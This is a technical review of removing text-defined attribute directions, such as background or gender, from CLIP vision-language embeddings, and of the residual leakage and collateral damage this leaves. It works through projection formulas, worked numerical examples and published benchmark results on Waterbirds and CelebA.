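# Residual leakage and collateral damage after removing text-defined directions from vision-language embeddings

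## How an attribute is named in text and projected out of an embedding

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns pictures and sentences into embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers, all the same length. A picture and a fitting caption end up close together in this joint embedding space. A person can therefore describe in words an attribute that a classifier should ignore, such as the water behind a bird or the gender of a face, find the direction that corresponds to the description, and subtract that direction from the embeddings. The method needs no labelled images and no training. However, a new predictor trained on the edited embeddings may still recover the attribute, which is called residual leakage. The subtraction may also remove other information, such as part of what distinguishes one class from another, which is called collateral damage.

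### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for every mismatched pair. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

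Each encoder first produces its own features. A linear map then projects them into the joint space, where CLIP scales every vector to length 1. A direction computed from text exists only after these steps. The image encoder's earlier features use different coordinates, in which "water background" has no position, so a result on those features concerns directions fitted to labelled images.

To classify images without training ("zero-shot"), the user writes a prompt for each class, for example "A photo of a {label}.", and embeds it. The image is assigned to the class whose prompt embedding c has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding x. Since both have length 1, this is also the class with the highest dot product x·c. The method is therefore a linear classifier whose weights are the prompt embeddings. CLIP reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled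 photographs, without using any of the 1.28 million training labels. On most datasets, though, Radford and colleagues found zero-shot accuracy 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier trained on labels. A prompt embedding gives only a rough direction for a class, and there is little reason to expect it to give a more exact one for an attribute.

### Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour

Two image datasets serve as running examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set the usual form of both. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The class is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is the background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Class and background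 together make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

The second case uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the attribute is gender as labelled in the dataset. The correlation between the two occurs naturally in the data, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

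Errors in such small groups have little effect on average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test images, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Zero-shot CLIP has the same weakness, even though the user doesn't train it on the skewed data. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.4% on average and 45.3% in the worst group on Waterbirds for one of the larger CLIP models.

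### From a description to a direction

The simplest direction to use for an attribute is the embedding of one prompt, such as "This is a water background." However, this embedding also contains whatever else the prompt has in common with other prompts. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,000 image captions at the final layer of CLIP's text encoder and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51, where unrelated directions in so large a space would give about 0. Chuang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the landbird class prompt and land prompts, and 0.66 between the landbird prompt and water prompts. Removing a vector whose cosine with the landbird prompt is 0.66 takes away 0.66², or about 44%, of that prompt's squared length, and most of that loss is very unlikely to be about water.

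Taking the difference of two prompts cancels much of what they share. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, ask a language model which spurious differences separate the classes, embed the two phrases it returns, such as "water background" and "land background", subtract one embedding from the other and scale the result to length 1. (Their method, RoboShot, belongs to the next section.)

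Several prompts can also define a subspace, the span of their embeddings. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues use four land prompts (a land background, a forest, a mountain and a wood) and four water prompts (a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port). Choosing the prompts takes judgement, because Sagawa and colleagues drew none of the dataset's backgrounds from mountains, beaches or ports, and a beach is partly land.

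Projecting out the span of whole prompt embeddings can remove more than the intended attribute. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The span of these two embeddings includes their difference, which is roughly gender, and their sum, which is roughly "doctor", so projecting it out deletes both. Lian and colleagues therefore build the span only from the differences, after averaging several phrasings for each gender so that the result doesn't depend on any single word.

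Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, object to the assumption that one linear direction explains the correlation for every possible input, and instead tailor the edit to each input. Other methods neutralise single coordinates of the embedding, but *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports that this disturbs other features and leaves part of the bias in place.

### The projection, with numbers

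Put the chosen directions side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The projection matrix is

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. (The formula requires that no column be a combination of the others.) Multiplying an embedding x by P removes every part of x that lies in the span of the columns and leaves the perpendicular remainder. With a single column v, the result is x − (x·v / v·v)v.

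Adila and colleagues use an example with two coordinates, one for water (negative values mean land) and one for landbird (negative values mean waterbird). A landbird photographed over water has the embedding x = (0.7, 0.3). The class prompt embeddings also include some background, with waterbird at (0.4, −0.6) and landbird at (−0.4, 0.6). The image scores 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so the classifier mislabels it. Suppose the text-defined direction is slightly off the water axis, at v = (0.9, 0.1). Then x·v = 0.66 and v·v = 0.82, and the projected image is (0.7, 0.3) − 0.805 × (0.9, 0.1) = (−0.024, 0.220). It now scores −0.14 for waterbird and 0.14 for landbird, so the classifier labels it correctly.

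The same arithmetic for all four groups, with the signs changed to suit, gives this:

| Image | Before | After | Zero-shot decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | (0.70, 0.30) | (−0.02, 0.22) | wrong, then right |
| Landbird on land | (−0.70, 0.30) | (−0.04, 0.37) | right both times |
| Waterbird on water | (0.70, −0.30) | (0.04, −0.37) | right both times |
| Waterbird on land | (−0.70, −0.30) | (0.02, −0.22) | wrong, then right |

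Worst-group accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, but the embeddings still reveal the background. Among landbirds, the second coordinate is 0.22 over water and 0.37 over land, so a threshold of 0.30 separates the two without error. All of this leakage comes from the small tilt in v. If v had been exactly (1, 0), the projection would have removed the background completely. The tilt also moved the bird coordinate, which was 0.30 for both landbirds before the projection. Real embeddings are noisy and have hundreds of dimensions, so the example doesn't prove anything about CLIP, but it shows that a projection can repair a classifier and still leave the attribute readable.

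### Which vectors to edit

The projection can act on the embeddings of class prompts, image-search queries, or images. Chuang and colleagues edit only the text embeddings, Adila and colleagues only the image embeddings, and Lian and colleagues both.

Projecting the image or the class prompt makes little difference to zero-shot decisions. P is symmetric, so (Px)·c = x·(Pc), and the two scores are identical before the edited vectors are scaled back to length 1. Rescaling can make them differ because the projection may have shortened the class prompts by different amounts.

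Leakage from images depends on whether the projection changes the image embeddings or only the class prompts. If only the class prompts change, a predictor trained on the image embeddings recovers the background as easily as before. Leakage from these embeddings is therefore not evidence about the projection. Residual leakage from images is worth measuring only when someone edits the image embeddings and passes them on.

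### The precedent in word embeddings

The procedure predates CLIP. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied it to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. They took the differences of ten pairs such as "she" and "he", used the main axis of those differences as the gender direction, and projected it out of words that should be neutral, while trying to keep those words' other associations intact. They also noted an "indirect bias" that involves no gendered word, such as "receptionist" lying nearer to "softball" than to "football". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, then showed that much of the gender association survives the projection. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender association before the edit and used k-means to sort their edited vectors into two clusters, which matched the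 original association for 92.5% of the words, against 99.9% before the projection. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others reached 88.9% accuracy, against 98.3% before. They argue that most pairs of words keep their old similarity, so words with the same stereotype stay together after the gender direction is removed. The clustering result is at least as informative as the classifier result, which is often cited as a sign of nonlinear leakage. K-means separates two clusters by a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could also have used much of the information that remained.

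### Probes, and the two failures defined

A probe is a small predictor trained on frozen embeddings to find out what they encode. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the coordinates and applies a threshold. A nonlinear probe can draw curved or broken boundaries. Common choices are a small neural network, a support vector machine with a radial kernel (which Gonen and Goldberg used), and a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the label of the most similar examples.

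The bird example shows the difference between the two types. After the projection, the four images lie in this order along the second coordinate: waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water, landbird on land. Because the backgrounds alternate, a single threshold can classify at most three of the four correctly, while a probe with several thresholds can classify all four.

Results from one nonlinear probe do not necessarily hold for others. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains three families of probes from scratch on the same edited embeddings. On a set of biographies, the nearest-neighbour probe recovered the most gender information, with 56.8% accuracy against 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. On a sentiment dataset, the same probe fell just below the guessing baseline, while a neural network stayed a point above it. The gaps are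 small, but the probes ranked differently on the two datasets.

Let E′ be the edited embedding and Z the attribute. Residual leakage exists if a predictor newly trained on E′ predicts Z on new images better than the best guess that ignores E′. The predictor must be newly trained because an old probe that relied on the deleted direction will fail even if other information about Z remains. The embedding is linearly guarded when no linear predictor of Z beats a constant guess. He, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, for an attribute with two values, this holds exactly when both groups have the same mean embedding. LEACE, an eraser fitted to labels, achieves this on its fitting data. A text-defined projection doesn't guarantee it, because it is constructed without using the group means of the images.

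The definition is harder to apply when the attribute is correlated with the class. On the Waterbirds training set, a probe that recognises only the bird predicts the background with 95% accuracy. He et al. call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what E′ reveals about Z among images of the same class. Only conditional leakage shows that the embedding still holds information about the background beyond what the bird implies. In the example above, conditional leakage is total.

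Collateral damage is the loss or distortion of any information other than Z. Some of it affects class information, and shows up when a newly trained class probe does worse on E′ than on the original embedding E. Some affects tasks that weren't considered when the direction was chosen. Lian and colleagues offer two measures that need no task labels: one minus the cosine similarity between an embedding and its edited version, and the change in similarity between an image and its text when both have been edited. The first also counts the intended change, since removing the attribute itself moves the vector. A drop in class accuracy isn't always collateral damage either, because a probe that used the background as a shortcut will lose accuracy on skewed data once the background is removed, even if all information about the bird is intact.

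Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, point out that projecting gender out of CLIP's text vectors also removes it from "a female doctor", and that an image generator given the edited vector produced images of men. This is a borderline case of collateral damage. Strictly by the definition, there was none, because only the target attribute was removed, but the user had specified gender as part of the prompt's content.

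## The view that changing the classifier's decisions is enough

A zero-shot bird classifier uses an image embedding only to find the closest class prompt. If the water behind a landbird no longer changes which prompt is closest, the user has a working classifier, even if another predictor could still detect the water. The two 2023 works that brought text-defined projection to CLIP follow this reasoning. Chuang and colleagues apply the projection to the class prompts, and Adila and colleagues apply it to the images. Adila and colleagues state that "we do not seek to produce fully-invariant representations".

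### Why a fixed classifier needs so little

With two classes, the classifier chooses waterbird when x·c₁ is greater than x·c₀, where x is the image embedding and c₁ and c₀ are the embeddings of the waterbird and landbird prompts. This is equivalent to x·w being positive, with w = c₁ − c₀, so the decision depends on one weighted sum of the embedding's several hundred coordinates. The background affects the decision only through its component along w, so background information in directions perpendicular to w can remain in the embedding without changing any predictions.

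Chuang and colleagues measured similarities that indicate how much background w contains. The waterbird prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with water prompts and 0.65 with land prompts. For the landbird prompt, the similarities are 0.66 with water and 0.75 with land. The dot product of "waterbird minus landbird" with "water minus land" is therefore about 0.14. A value of 0 would mean that the classifier gave no weight to the difference between water and land. The dot product of "blond minus dark" with "female minus male" is about 0.13.

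Editing the text is enough to correct w, because projecting the class prompts gives the same scores as projecting the images, up to rescaling. Projecting both adds nothing, since the projection matrix satisfies P² = P and so (Px)·(Pc) = x·(Pc).

Rescaling the class prompts to length 1 can change the decision, whereas rescaling the image cannot, because it multiplies the scores for all classes by the same factor. For example, if the projection leaves two prompts with lengths 0.5 and 0.6, raw scores of 0.10 and 0.11 become 0.20 and 0.18, and the prediction switches from the second class to the first. Lian and colleagues argue that images and text both need editing because contrastive training encodes the bias jointly in the two. Under a plain projection, however, editing both instead of just one can change zero-shot decisions only through this rescaling of the prompts.

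Editing only the text takes less work, since there may be two class prompts and millions of images, but it leaves all of the background information in the stored image embeddings.

### The calibrated projection

Chuang and colleagues start from the plain projection P₀, which removes the span of prompts such as "This is a water background." They expect it to be inaccurate, because a handful of prompts describes an attribute only roughly. To correct it they add pairs of prompts that name the same class with different attributes, such as "A photo of a male celebrity with dark hair" and the same sentence with "female". After a good edit, the two members of a pair should nearly coincide. The calibrated projection is the matrix P that minimises

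‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the set S of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of a pair, and λ sets how much the pairs count against staying close to P₀.

To solve this, put the differences zᵢ − zⱼ side by side as the columns of a matrix D and write μ for λ/|S|. The objective becomes ‖P − P₀‖² + μ‖PD‖². Setting its derivative to zero gives 2(P − P₀) + 2μPDDᵀ = 0, or P(I + μDDᵀ) = P₀, and therefore

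P* = P₀(I + μDDᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ and leaves it alone elsewhere. If σ² is the eigenvalue of DDᵀ for such a direction, the component along it is multiplied by 1/(1 + μσ²). Take a single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9, so that the squared distance between the two is 0.2. At λ = 1000, the value Chuang and colleagues use, the factor is 1/201, and about half a percent of the component remains. Calibration thus comes close to a second projection, along differences between full descriptions, before P₀ removes the attribute prompts themselves. (P* isn't symmetric. The equivalent edit to the images uses its transpose.)

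Chuang and colleagues tested both versions with two of CLIP's image encoders, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-L/14 (a larger transformer). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and encoder | Unedited | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6 (77.3) | 48.1 (83.6) | 74.0 (78.7) |
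| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 (84.4) | 61.4 (86.4), doubtful | 68.8 (84.5) |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9 (82.3) | 61.4 (86.4) | 82.2 (84.4) |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 (87.6) | 71.1 (87.0) | 76.1 (86.2) |

Two cells in the plain column are identical, and one of them is probably a copying error. The CelebA figure for ResNet-50 recurs in a separate experiment by Chuang and colleagues, which suggests that the Waterbirds figure is wrong. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) lists 45.3% for the Waterbirds cell, with the same average of 86.4%. If that figure is right, the plain projection did not help the worst group there.

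The plain projection is unreliable. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy with both encoders. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.5 points while average accuracy rose. The calibrated version raised worst-group accuracy in all four rows and lowered average accuracy only in the last.

In further tests with ResNet-50, calibration without P₀ reached 81.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, almost as high as the full method, but only 55.6% on Waterbirds. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to gender being easier to describe in a prompt than a background. Raising λ from 200 to 1000 increased worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.8% to 74.0% but lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%.

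The class names in the pairs mattered most. With pairs that mention only the attribute, worst-group accuracy fell to 57.5% on Waterbirds and to 52.8% on CelebA, 23 points below the unedited classifier. The successful edit is therefore fitted to the classes the classifier will use. This is not a problem if the classifier won't change, but it gives little reason to expect the same matrix to work for other classes.

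### The same text embedding in a search engine and an image generator

Chuang and colleagues also used edited text embeddings to search FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age. They used ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person", and looked at the top 1,000 results. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio of the most over-represented group's share to an equal share. For two genders, a value of 0.206 means that one makes up about 61% of the results.

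With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, gender skew fell from 0.206 to 0.146 under the plain projection and to 0.102 under the calibrated one. With ViT-L/14, the plain projection raised gender skew to 0.349, or about 71% for one gender, and the calibrated projection left it at 0.200, close to where it started. Racial skew with ViT-L/14 fell from 0.768 to 0.605 under the plain projection and to 0.461 under the calibrated one.

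The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP text embeddings as prompts, and it still produced skewed images from the equalised embedding of "a photo of a doctor". Chuang and colleagues attributed this to the generator's own bias, learned from different data. They had to shift the embedding towards "female" and adjust the shift by checking the generated images. For the professions used in fitting, this cut the gap between the shares of men and women from 0.64 to 0.17, as judged by human annotators. When they applied one matrix to ten other professions, the gender gap fell only from 0.68 to 0.45, and the racial gap rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

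An embedding that is neutral for the zero-shot classifier is thus not neutral for every system that uses it. If only decisions matter, the edit has to be checked again for each system.

### RoboShot's example in full

RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, prompts a language model for both the true and the spurious differences between the classes. The true ones might be "short beak" and "long beak". RoboShot turns each list into a set of perpendicular text-defined directions. It subtracts the component along each spurious direction from every image embedding, rescaling to length 1 after each subtraction, and then doubles the component along each direction from the list of true differences. It leaves the class prompts unchanged.

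In the worked example from the previous section, removing the direction 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird changed the landbird over water from 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird to −0.0244 water + 0.2195 landbird. That corrected the decision, but the landbird component lost about a quarter of its size. For an image with w of water and b of landbird, the algebra gives

new landbird component = 0.988b − 0.110w

so the projection itself destroys only about 1% of the landbird component. The rest of the missing quarter is background that has entered the class coordinate with a negative sign. For a landbird over land, w is negative and the same term adds to the component, which rises from 0.30 to 0.37.

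The boosting step, with a helpful direction of 0.1 water + 0.9 landbird, gives the landbird over water a water component of −0.0006 and a landbird component of 0.4337. This raises the landbird prompt's lead over the waterbird prompt from 0.28 to 0.52. The step also raises the landbird component of the landbird over land to 0.737, so the difference in that component between the two backgrounds roughly doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30.

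This arithmetic leaves out the rescaling to length 1. Rescaling after the removal would put both landbirds on the same point and hide the background completely, but only because the example has just two coordinates. If both images also have a third, unrelated coordinate of 0.6, their landbird components after removal and rescaling are 0.34 over water and 0.53 over land, so a threshold still separates them.

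### What the theorems establish about noisy text directions

Adila and colleagues assume that every embedding is a sum of k perpendicular concepts, of which some are harmful, some helpful and the rest benign. The text direction for a harmful concept has a fixed coefficient γ on that concept and random noise, with mean zero and variance σ², on each of the others. Suppose that the image has the coefficient α on the harmful concept and that RoboShot removes a single direction. The coefficient that remains is then, on average, at most

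α × (k − 1)σ² / (γ² + (k − 1)σ²)

in absolute size. Without noise this is zero. With γ = 1, σ = 0.1 and 101 concepts, it is half of α. The noise on any one concept is small, but it adds up over a hundred of them. (The version in their main text is looser and has a further term for every additional direction.) A companion theorem covers the boosting step. Without noise the helpful coefficient doubles, and with the numbers above it grows by at least half.

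These theorems average over random draws of the text direction, but a user draws one direction and applies it to every image, so the average can leave out leakage that the user would have. In the worked example, the tilt of +0.1 towards landbird adds −0.110w to the class coordinate, and a tilt of −0.1 would add +0.110w. These terms cancel in the average, but with either direction alone, the term is present in every image and a probe can use it.

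The assumption of mean-zero noise is also optimistic. Adila and colleagues note that CLIP's embedding of "land" mixes in things that often appear with land, such as sky and cattle, and this kind of error points the same way every time. When they averaged the embeddings of many related phrases to cancel these associations, RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 31.5% to 55.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%. In a simulation with three concepts, the method worked well as long as the noise stayed below 10 to 20% of the signal.

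### RoboShot's results, with and without boosting

Adila and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders and two similar models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used PACS, which shows the same kinds of objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which combines four photo collections. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the unedited images, then after removal only, then after removal and boosting.

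| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9, 50.4, 54.4 | 27.3, 35.8, 45.2 | 50.3, 41.6, 41.0 | 35.8, 59.0, 54.8 |
| CelebA | 72.7, 81.5, 80.5 | 74.3, 82.8, 82.6 | 77.2, 78.0, 83.4 | 79.7, 75.6, 77.2 |
| PACS | 82.1, 83.7, 86.3 | 79.8, 79.8, 83.9 | 77.1, 78.0, 73.8 | 82.6, 83.0, 89.5 |
| VLCS | 20.5, 22.7, 33.0 | 4.2, 6.8, 12.6 | 33.0, 30.7, 39.8 | 24.7, 24.4, 25.0 |

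On a set of chest X-rays, with a medical version of CLIP, the corresponding figures were 28.9%, 41.8% and 41.6%.

The full RoboShot method improved results for the worst group in 14 of these 17 cases and hurt them in three: ALIGN on Waterbirds, AltCLIP on CelebA and ALIGN on PACS. Removal alone improved them in 12 cases and hurt them in four. For the two CLIP encoders, removal accounts for all of the gain on CelebA, but most of the gain on PACS and VLCS comes from boosting, so RoboShot's main results are only partly evidence about removal.

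Average accuracy rose by about four to five points on CelebA with every model. On Waterbirds it fell from 88.7% to 79.9% with ViT-L/14 and from 72.0% to 50.9% with ALIGN, which is close to chance for a two-class task.

Adila and colleagues trace the ALIGN failure to its text embeddings, in which the spurious and helpful directions are hard to tell apart, so removing one damages the other. They also looked at the margin, the score of the right class minus that of the wrong one. Removal raises the margin for birds on an unusual background and lowers it for birds on the usual one. In the worked example, the margin rises from −0.20 to 0.28 for the landbird over water and falls from 0.92 to 0.48 for the landbird over land. Both are classified correctly afterwards, but on real images the loss can outweigh the gain, as it did with ALIGN.

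The results depend heavily on the choice of language model. With the ViT-B/32 encoder on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% using ChatGPT's answers and between 32.4% and 39.9% using those of three weaker models. The weaker models still beat the unedited baseline on Waterbirds, but on PACS, answers from GPT-2 and LLaMA lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.1% to 74.0% and 71.9%, respectively. Adila and colleagues' conclusion that weaker language models still beat the baseline therefore does not hold on every dataset.

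### How later work judged the two methods

Later authors mostly treat both methods as baselines. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) replaces the projection with nonlinear functions for both images and text, fitted to training images with labels predicted by CLIP. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 78.1% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, about ten points above the calibrated projection on each. With ResNet-50, the two methods were nearly equal on Waterbirds, and the calibrated projection scored higher on CelebA (82.2% against 80.4%). The comparison favours FairerCLIP somewhat, because it needs images and uses attribute labels to choose its settings.

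Molahasani and colleagues judge that the projections used by Chuang and colleagues and by RoboShot "struggle in WG [worst-group] gains". Their method, PRISM, also edits embeddings without images. It learns a linear map from scene descriptions written by a language model, and with ViT-L/14 it reached 84.2% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA.

Their simpler variant, PRISM-mini, is more informative about projection because it uses the plain formula for P₀, with attributes named by a language model. It scored 69.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 45.3% they list for the plain projection of Chuang and colleagues. PRISM-mini projects both images and text, but because P² = P, this could explain the difference only through rescaling. The wording of the prompts is a more likely cause. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, PRISM-mini lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 70.3%.

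*SegDebias* (2025), which uses image segmentation, also reports better worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 than either projection. It attributes the small drop in average accuracy on CelebA to the loss of shortcuts that had helped the unedited classifier. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reran RoboShot on Waterbirds with another CLIP encoder and measured accuracies of 59.2% in the worst group and 75.8% on average, below the results of its own method.

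These rankings are tentative because the papers report different baselines. For unedited CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 27.3%, Molahasani and colleagues 36.4%, and Chuang and colleagues 45.3%. Their tests use different class prompts and may use different model weights. This 18-point spread before any editing is as large as many of the improvements being compared.

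### When someone trains a new classifier

All of these tests keep the zero-shot classifier in place, and for that use, changing its decisions is enough. A company that sorts photographs with two fixed prompts and never passes the embeddings on can judge the edit by the classifier's decisions alone. It would still have to measure those decisions separately for each group, because projections often made results worse for the worst-performing group.

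The argument no longer applies once someone trains a new model on the image embeddings. Chuang and colleagues reproduce results for linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way on CLIP's unedited embeddings of the skewed Waterbirds and CelebA training sets. With ResNet-50, average accuracy was 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 7.9% and 11.9%. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 65.9% on Waterbirds and 28.3% on CelebA. Three of these four worst-group accuracies are far below those of zero-shot CLIP. Editing the class prompts wouldn't change these figures, because the trained classifier doesn't use the prompts.

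RoboShot does change the image embeddings, so a new classifier would at least start from different data. But Adila and colleagues tested only zero-shot decisions and trained no probe for the attribute. Their theorems also omit the term that made the background readable in the worked example. Anyone who wants to predict gender from these embeddings isn't restricted to w, and can look for it in every direction the projection left unchanged.

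## The view that the attribute is linear and only the direction is wrong

On this view, image embeddings store an attribute such as background or gender along one or a few directions, and a text prompt gives only an approximation of them. A predictor that still finds the background after a projection may only be using the part that the projection missed, much as all of the leakage in the worked example came from the small tilt in v. Chuang and colleagues allowed for this kind of error when they added calibration to their projection. If this view is right, leakage is a reason to find better directions, or more of them, but not to abandon linear removal.

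### How much a misaimed projection leaves

Let δ be the mean embedding of the water images minus that of the land images, and let v be a text-defined direction of length 1. Projecting out v turns δ into δ − (δ·v)v. If r is the cosine between v and δ, the removed part has length r‖δ‖, so by Pythagoras the remaining part has length √(1 − r²)‖δ‖.

To turn this into probe accuracy, suppose that the two groups are equally large and normally distributed, with the same noise σ in every direction. The best linear probe then has accuracy Φ(D/2), where D = ‖δ‖/σ is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The projection multiplies D by √(1 − r²). With D = 3, a newly trained probe reaches these accuracies:

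| Cosine r | Share of δ that remains | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 90.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 85.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 74.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 58.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |

Accuracy falls slowly because the projection removes only a share r² of the squared distance, or a quarter at r = 0.5. When the direction is only 26 degrees off (r = 0.9), the probe still classifies three in four images correctly.

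Removing several directions can compensate for their poor alignment with δ. If they are perpendicular to each other, the share of δ that remains is √(1 − r₁² − r₂² − …), so four directions with a cosine of 0.45 each remove as much of δ as one with a cosine of 0.9. Removing four also deletes three more dimensions of whatever else the embedding holds.

The equal-noise assumption matters because a text-defined direction can be nearly parallel to δ and still remove almost none of the leakage, if the part of δ it misses has little noise. Suppose the group means differ by 3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in another, with noise of 1 and 0.1 respectively. The second difference is four times its noise, so D is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the best probe reaches 99.4%. The first coordinate has a cosine of 0.99 with δ, but after it is removed, a probe that uses only the second still reaches 97.7%. The equal-noise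 formula would have predicted 63%.

### Cosines measured in CLIP

*AIR* (Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2025) measures the cosine between image and text directions for pairs of object classes. It subtracts the average image embedding of one class from that of the other, does the same with the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a cat", and reports one minus the cosine between the two differences. Across eight CLIP-type models and six datasets, this mismatch grew with the distance between the two classes' average image embeddings.

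In the ImageNet example, the mismatch is 0.285 for Scottish terrier versus Bernese mountain dog (r ≈ 0.72) and 0.576 for grey wolf versus Bernese mountain dog (r ≈ 0.42). With equal noise and groups three standard deviations apart, projecting out these text-defined directions would still leave a new probe with 85% accuracy on the first pair and 91% on the second.

The mismatch between text and image directions could be smaller or larger for backgrounds and genders than for breeds of dog. Two sets of bird photographs that differ mainly in background probably have average embeddings that lie close together, and Liu and colleagues found smaller mismatches in such cases. On the other hand, captions often leave out the background, which gives CLIP less training in aligning it with text. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) found in *WRING Out the Bias* that text-defined directions debias less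 than directions taken from images, which is some evidence that the problem extends to attributes. Measuring r for "water background" minus "land background" would test the view directly and would take only a few prompts and a set of images with background labels.

### What the modality gap explains

CLIP places all image embeddings in one region of the joint space and all text embeddings in another, a separation that Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports that the cosine between a small photograph from CIFAR-10 and its correct label is typically only about 0.25. In *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues found that two coordinates are enough to tell images from texts without error.

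The gap might seem to rule out using a text-defined direction on images, but a constant offset cancels when one prompt is subtracted from another. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models a text embedding as the mean of all texts plus an offset for the concept, and an image embedding as the mean of all images plus the same offset. "Water background" minus "land background" then contains no text mean at all. (The cancellation is approximate, because the model describes embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1.)

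*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) tested centring, which subtracts each modality's mean, on captioned photographs. Before centring, average cosine similarity was about 0.3 within each modality and about 0 between them. Afterwards, all the averages were about 0. This shows that centring removes the offset, but not that the remaining directions match, since unrelated directions would also average 0.

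A single prompt's embedding includes the text mean, which cancels when one prompt is subtracted from another. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.51 between captions, which implies that about half of a text embedding's squared length is common to all texts. If that common half is perpendicular to δ, no single prompt can have a cosine above 0.70 with δ, and by the table above, a new probe would still reach at least 85.8%. Projecting out both the water and the land prompt avoids this limit but also deletes the common part.

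Moving the image and text regions closer together doesn't help either, because adding the same vector to every text leaves the differences between texts unchanged. It can also harm classification. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved images and texts towards each other by a fraction α of the gap vector g, the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. Across ten datasets, zero-shot accuracy rose at first and then fell as α grew. The shift adds −α(g·c) to the score of the class with prompt embedding c, so it favours some classes over others regardless of the image.

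The remaining problem is that images and texts may arrange the same concepts differently. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the neighbours of each class once by image embeddings and once by text embeddings, and measured the share of pairs whose order differed. For one CLIP model, the share was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet. Two unrelated rankings would give 0.5. The shares near 0.50 are hard to reconcile with the cosines of 0.42 and 0.72, because unrelated directions in several hundred dimensions have cosines near 0. The ranking test counts swaps between distant classes as heavily as swaps between close ones, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

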